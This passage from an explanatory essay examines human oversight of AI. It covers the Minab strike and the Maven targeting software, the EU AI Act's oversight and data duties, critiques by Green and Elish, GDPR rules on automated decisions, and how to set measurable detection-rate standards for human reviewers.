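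Faster targeting produces more mistakes in a given period, even if the error rate stays the same. If one record in 500 is wrong and reviewers cannot tell which, a list of 1,000 targets would contain about two mistakes. At that rate, the 13,000 targets that US and Israeli forces had hit after a month would include about 26. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review each target is "exceedingly small".

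### What an independent check needed

Targets normally go through legal review before a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves them. An intelligence officer might confirm that the coordinates match a building on the naval base, a lawyer might confirm that a naval base is a lawful target, and a commander might decide that the building is worth striking. If the record they all rely on labels a school as part of the base, all three can do their jobs properly and still approve a strike on the school. A fourth reviewer using the same record would not help, because the reviewers' errors are not independent.

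An independent reviewer would have needed evidence from outside the database, such as a recent satellite image, an online map or a report from someone in Minab, and the authority to hold the strike until somebody resolved the discrepancy. Target vetting is an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether the command used this procedure.

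The US military once had more people checking targets for civilians. Earlier safeguards included several sources of intelligence and teams that advised on the civilian environment, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). A programme started in 2022 called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to Allam (2026) in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Torpey reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one and that nobody from such a team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. A Central Command spokesman denied that only one person had the job, according to TribLive.

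A separate source can also be out of date. A former Pentagon worker told TribLive that the military's list of places it must not strike was well known to be old and that work on updating it had stopped.

Software could do part of this work. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and having a person review any conflict. If this flagged 100 of 1,000 targets and each took 30 minutes to examine, the review would take 50 hours, or a little over four analyst shifts. The comparison would have had a good chance of catching the Minab school, which was on Google Maps, but it would miss a clinic or shelter that no map showed.

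### Whether the same error could have happened without AI

Albergotti's sources blame the people who compile target lists over many years. The Minab base was a fixed site that the military had probably chosen long before the war, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The sources argue that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search or a closer comparison of images could have revealed the school. In March, officials also told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause.

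The error at Minab closely resembles an earlier one made without AI. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after the CIA, using old maps, mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

The officials who later blamed over-reliance on Maven, along with bad intelligence and outdated images, had been involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They had probably seen more evidence than those who spoke within two weeks of the strike, so their account deserves more weight. But they too were unnamed, and a military command may benefit from sharing the blame with a supplier.

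Both explanations could be partly right. People left the wrong label in the database, and a war planned without AI might well have included the same target. Maven may still have made the strike more likely by letting planners process targets faster, or by giving users the impression that the intelligence had already been checked. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions.

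*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia increased when the United States introduced AI into targeting there, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. The increase could have had other causes, such as more strikes or looser rules.

Older war plans would show whether planners had already chosen the building for an opening attack. Maven's logs could show how it ranked the site, whether users saw the warning about old data, and how long they kept the record open. Investigators could also compare how often staff rechecked fixed targets before and after adopting Maven. If staff skipped the check just as often before, the software probably made little difference. If checks became rarer, and users said they had expected Maven to flag problems, the case that they relied on it too much would be much stronger.

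Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Cohen's sources say Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned. By early July, the Pentagon had not asked the DIA for the usual detailed review of all the images and other intelligence about a strike. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, but Cohen's sources said both could have been done at the same time.

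## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act will require companies to build certain AI systems so that people can oversee them. The Act came into force in August 2024, but these duties do not start until December 2027. They will cover systems used in areas such as hiring, exam marking and medical devices. The Act also has rules on data quality, so it covers bad input as well as human review. It does not set a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

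### Which systems the Act covers

The oversight duty, in Article 14, applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two categories of these systems. The first covers products, and safety components of products, that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess, including many medical devices. The second covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as education, employment, policing, asylum and the courts. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

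The table shows how the rules would probably apply to some of the uses in medicine, education, law and war.

| Use of AI | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marking suspicious areas on mammograms | Yes | Medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Marking students' exams | Yes | Education use in Annex III |
| Helping a judge research and apply the law | Yes | Court use in Annex III |
| Helping a law firm draft a brief | Usually not | Annex III covers courts, not the parties' lawyers |
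| Choosing military targets | No | The Act excludes purely military systems |

Under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose chatbot counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. An organisation that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can also take on the provider's duties, as a school might if it set up an ordinary chatbot to mark exams. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

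A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", according to the draft quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox explains that this is because a human reviewer does not change what the system is for. There are exceptions for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task or improve work that a person has already completed.

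Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in one exception, which relies on human review but removes the duty to make that review effective. It covers systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Automation bias could still lead the person to change a sound assessment to match the AI. The provider decides whether the exception applies, and no authority checks that decision before the product goes on sale.

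### What a reviewer must be able to do

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider of an AI system, usually the company that develops it, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Providers can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

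The provider must enable reviewers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table applies them to a radiologist working with AI.

| Clause | What the reviewer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know which kinds of cancer the AI often misses |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Know that an unmarked image can make a reader less watchful |
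| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 10 means high risk, not a 10% chance of cancer |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Recall a woman whose image the AI scored as low-risk |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Switch the AI off after an update produces absurd scores |

The five abilities cover what a reviewer knows or can do, not how well the review works. A radiologist with two seconds per image could nominally have all five and still miss most of the AI's errors. Awareness of automation bias also does little to correct it, as the training in the flight simulator experiments showed.

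Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because a second reviewer who relies on the first adds little protection.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exemption could remove the second check where a mistake would do the most harm.

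### Duties to check the data

The European Commission's *Article 10* page sets out the provider's duties for training and testing data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The provider must also examine its assumptions about what the data measure. This is useful because those assumptions can be wrong, as they were in the American hospital software that used cost as a measure of need.

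Article 10 also requires providers to look for biases likely to harm people, especially where a system's output affects its future input. If hospital software gives a patient a low priority, the patient may receive less care and so cost less to treat, and next year's data will make the low priority look right. A regulator could use these rules to ask why a provider chose cost as the software's target. The rules would achieve much less if the provider only had to write down the assumption behind that choice.

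Finding such a bias can require sensitive data. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, needed data on race to discover how the hospital software treated Black patients. Deployers have no obligation to look for bias, but the 2026 amendments allow them, as well as providers, to process sensitive data to find and correct it where this is strictly necessary. Both may do so only if other data would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

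The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's own duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. But they remain free to organise their own staff, and the Act does not limit how many cases a reviewer handles.

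Deployers who control the input data must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. A hospital would probably break this rule if it used children's scans in a system designed for adults. The rule is less useful against a single false blood test result in a patient's note, because it does not expressly require each input to be accurate. EU data protection law separately requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, which covers the patient's note but not, for example, an outdated company travel policy.

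### Dates after the 2026 amendments

None of these duties for high-risk systems had begun to apply by early December 2026, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July, postponed them.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

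Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which would have made compliance more expensive. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, likewise gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

Many older systems will remain exempt for longer. If a company first sells a hiring system in October 2027, it can keep selling copies of that model after December without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This gives companies a reason to release systems before the deadline and to avoid major improvements afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

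The amendments also weakened a more general duty that already applied. Organisations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to help staff develop it, but need not guarantee any particular level. An employer can probably comply by offering suitable training, even if some staff learn little from it. The stricter requirement that reviewers of high-risk systems be competent will not apply until Article 26 does.

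### Responsibility for automation bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little explanation for why the Act names automation bias but not other biases, such as the opposite tendency to distrust algorithms.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the training and the working environment. A software company cannot stop a hospital from giving a tired radiologist too many images. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must deal with the causes they control. This reading is sensible, but a court could reject it.

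A provider might only put a warning in the manual, which would probably achieve as little as the "Verify" prompt in the simulator experiments. Or the provider might make the warnings so strong that reviewers reject much correct output. The provider would then look careful, but the extra mistakes would harm the deployer and the people affected by the decisions.

Proving a breach would also be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision rarely shows that automation bias caused it. In the study by Taib and colleagues, the median reader missed about twice as many unmarked cancers with the AI as without it, so nearly half of the cancers missed with the AI would have been missed anyway. A court could not tell from these figures alone whether the AI had caused a particular miss.

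Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical kind of proof. Experts could examine what the deployer told its reviewers and use time stamps to see how long the reviewers spent on each decision. The logs that Article 26 requires should help. However, unless another law requires the deployer to keep them longer, it could delete them after six months, before some disputes begin.

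People may sometimes disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. Suppose the system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the list fails the provider's test, but inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. A reviewer might reasonably consider the list fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics. It would be hard to prove that automation bias led the reviewer to accept an unfair list if people disagreed about whether it was unfair.

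They propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, and hold both providers and deployers responsible. Testing each oversight arrangement experimentally would provide the best evidence, but they doubt lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies government use of algorithms, doubts that such rules protect people at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that they assume people can judge when an algorithm is wrong, although research showed that people were bad at this. He argued that the promise of oversight still makes flawed systems seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

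Suppose a welfare office wants to use an AI that gets 8% of claims wrong. Politicians object, so the office promises that staff will check every answer. If the staff catch a quarter of the errors, 6% of claims still go wrong. The check removes some errors, but its main effect is to win approval for a system the politicians would otherwise have refused.

Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. The welfare office would therefore learn, before using the system on real claims, that its staff catch only a quarter of the errors.

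Green's proposal would delay some useful systems. The evidence should include how often the existing process goes wrong. If the welfare office's staff already made mistakes on 12% of claims without AI, even the poorly supervised system would be an improvement. The proposal does not rule out such a system, since the office could present the comparison as part of its case. Breast screening with AI in Sweden might also pass, because researchers tested the radiologists and the AI together.

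*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Article 14 for not seriously addressing the problem that more accurate AI is harder to supervise. The criticism is fair, although a more accurate system can still be safer overall.

### Blame for the nearest person

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often blame the nearest human operator, such as a reviewer, for the failure of a system that the operator only partly controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

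One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve was stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to believe that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made serious mistakes, but the panel's designers had given them misleading information.

Article 14 could make this kind of blame easier, because a company can point out that the reviewer had the power to override the AI. The Act's duties fall on providers and deployers rather than on individual reviewers, which gives reviewers some protection from regulators but does not stop an employer from disciplining them.

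Blame should depend on the time, evidence and authority a person had, not only on whose name is on the approval. The Delaware lawyer Richard Rollo could have read the cases in his brief before filing it, so it was reasonable to penalize him for the false descriptions. An officer who had 43 seconds to approve a target and saw only a false record would have had much less chance to prevent the mistake.

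### What people gain from a human decision-maker

Oversight can also have benefits that a detection rate does not measure. If a bank rejects a loan application, the applicant may want to explain that a missed payment resulted from the bank's own mistake. A reviewer with the authority to change the decision can listen and ask for proof. The applicant can therefore contest the decision with evidence that the AI never had, so the reviewer does not have to spot the error alone.

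Human review can also support accountability, because somebody has to explain the decision and answer questions about it. Many people would consider it an insult to their dignity if a machine decided whether they could keep their home without anyone considering their circumstances, perhaps even if the machine made fewer mistakes than a person.

These are good reasons to give people access to a human decision-maker, but they do not make routine approval an effective safety check. They also depend on the reviewer being able to change the result. A clerk who can only read out a computer-generated explanation offers little accountability and no useful appeal. Appeals also do not help people who are unaware that the AI made a mistake, as many patients with a missed cancer would be.

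The other reply to Green is that organisations can test and improve oversight instead of assuming that it fails. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) cautions that effective oversight is hard to check with traditional compliance tests. Still, researchers have measured how pilots, radiologists and teachers respond to wrong advice, and some changes to the work have helped. Green's own proposal depends on such testing, so the two positions partly overlap.

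### Human involvement in name only

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. They are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the consent of the person affected. A company can avoid the restriction by involving a human reviewer in the decision, so it has a reason to add one who does very little.

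In 2018, European data protection authorities endorsed guidelines that require human review to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a bank then decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that this was so even though someone at the bank had the formal power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a company could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still make an automated decision under the GDPR.

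In the same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved in the decisions, but the court found that, on the evidence Uber provided, their involvement was little more than symbolic.

Real human involvement can therefore take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not stop a system from being high-risk under the AI Act. The AI Act makes human involvement one of the conditions for using such a system lawfully.

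Agreement with the computer does not prove that a review is nominal. Suppose bank staff follow an AI's recommendation on 990 of 1,000 applications and correctly overrule it on the other ten. They caught 83% of its errors if it was wrong 12 times, but only 25% if it was wrong 40 times. A court that knew only the 99% agreement rate could not tell which was the case.

### What a measurable standard would contain

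Harmonised standards turn the Act's general requirements into technical specifications, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A provider that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The details of the human oversight standard could therefore have more practical effect than the wording of Article 14.

DIN, the German standards body, published a draft of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. The draft's contents list includes sections on testing for automation bias, reaction times, overload and the independence of reviewers. If the final standard requires a test but sets no pass mark, a provider could record a poor result and still claim to comply. Until a standard is ready, organisations can use national advice such as the human oversight guide from Spain's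 AI agency, AESIA (2025).

Outsiders have had trouble following the drafting process. On 27 November, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Laux and Ruschemeier warn that industry interests can capture technical standardisation, so it is important to know who supports or opposes a pass mark.

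The pass mark should depend on how often the AI is wrong. If e is the AI's error rate and r is the highest acceptable residual error rate, the detection rate must be at least

1 − r/e

If a benefits office uses an AI that is wrong on 4% of claims and will accept errors on no more than 1%, its reviewers must catch at least 75% of the AI's errors. If they also change 0.5% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones, they must catch about 87% of its errors to meet the same limit. The table gives a possible standard for this office.

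| Requirement | What the office would have to show |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Reviewers catch at least 87% of errors, with separate results for the most harmful kinds |
| Wrong rejections | Reviewers spoil no more than 0.5% of correct answers |
| Time per case | Reviewers have as much time in ordinary work as they had in the test |
| Evidence | Reviewers can see the claimant's documents as well as the AI's summary |
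| Authority | Reviewers can reject an answer without a manager's permission |
| Retesting | The office repeats the test after a major change to the AI, the claims or the workload |

The office could measure the detection rate by planting errors, but the test would need to be fairly large. Catching 45 of 50 errors would not be enough, because the true rate could still be as low as 78%. Catching 184 of 200 would just meet the requirement.

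The office should use the same test to set the time limit for each claim. Four reviewers who each work seven hours can check 280 claims a day at six minutes per claim. If 800 claims arrive each day, they have only about two minutes for each. Reviewers who do well with six minutes per claim may not do well with two, so the office would have to hire more reviewers, send fewer claims through the AI or repeat the test at the faster pace.

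The office should also record how often reviewers reject the AI's answers, how often managers reverse those rejections and how long a rejection takes. If approving a claim takes one click and rejecting it takes 20 minutes of paperwork, a reviewer with a daily target has a strong reason to approve doubtful claims, even with full authority to reject them.
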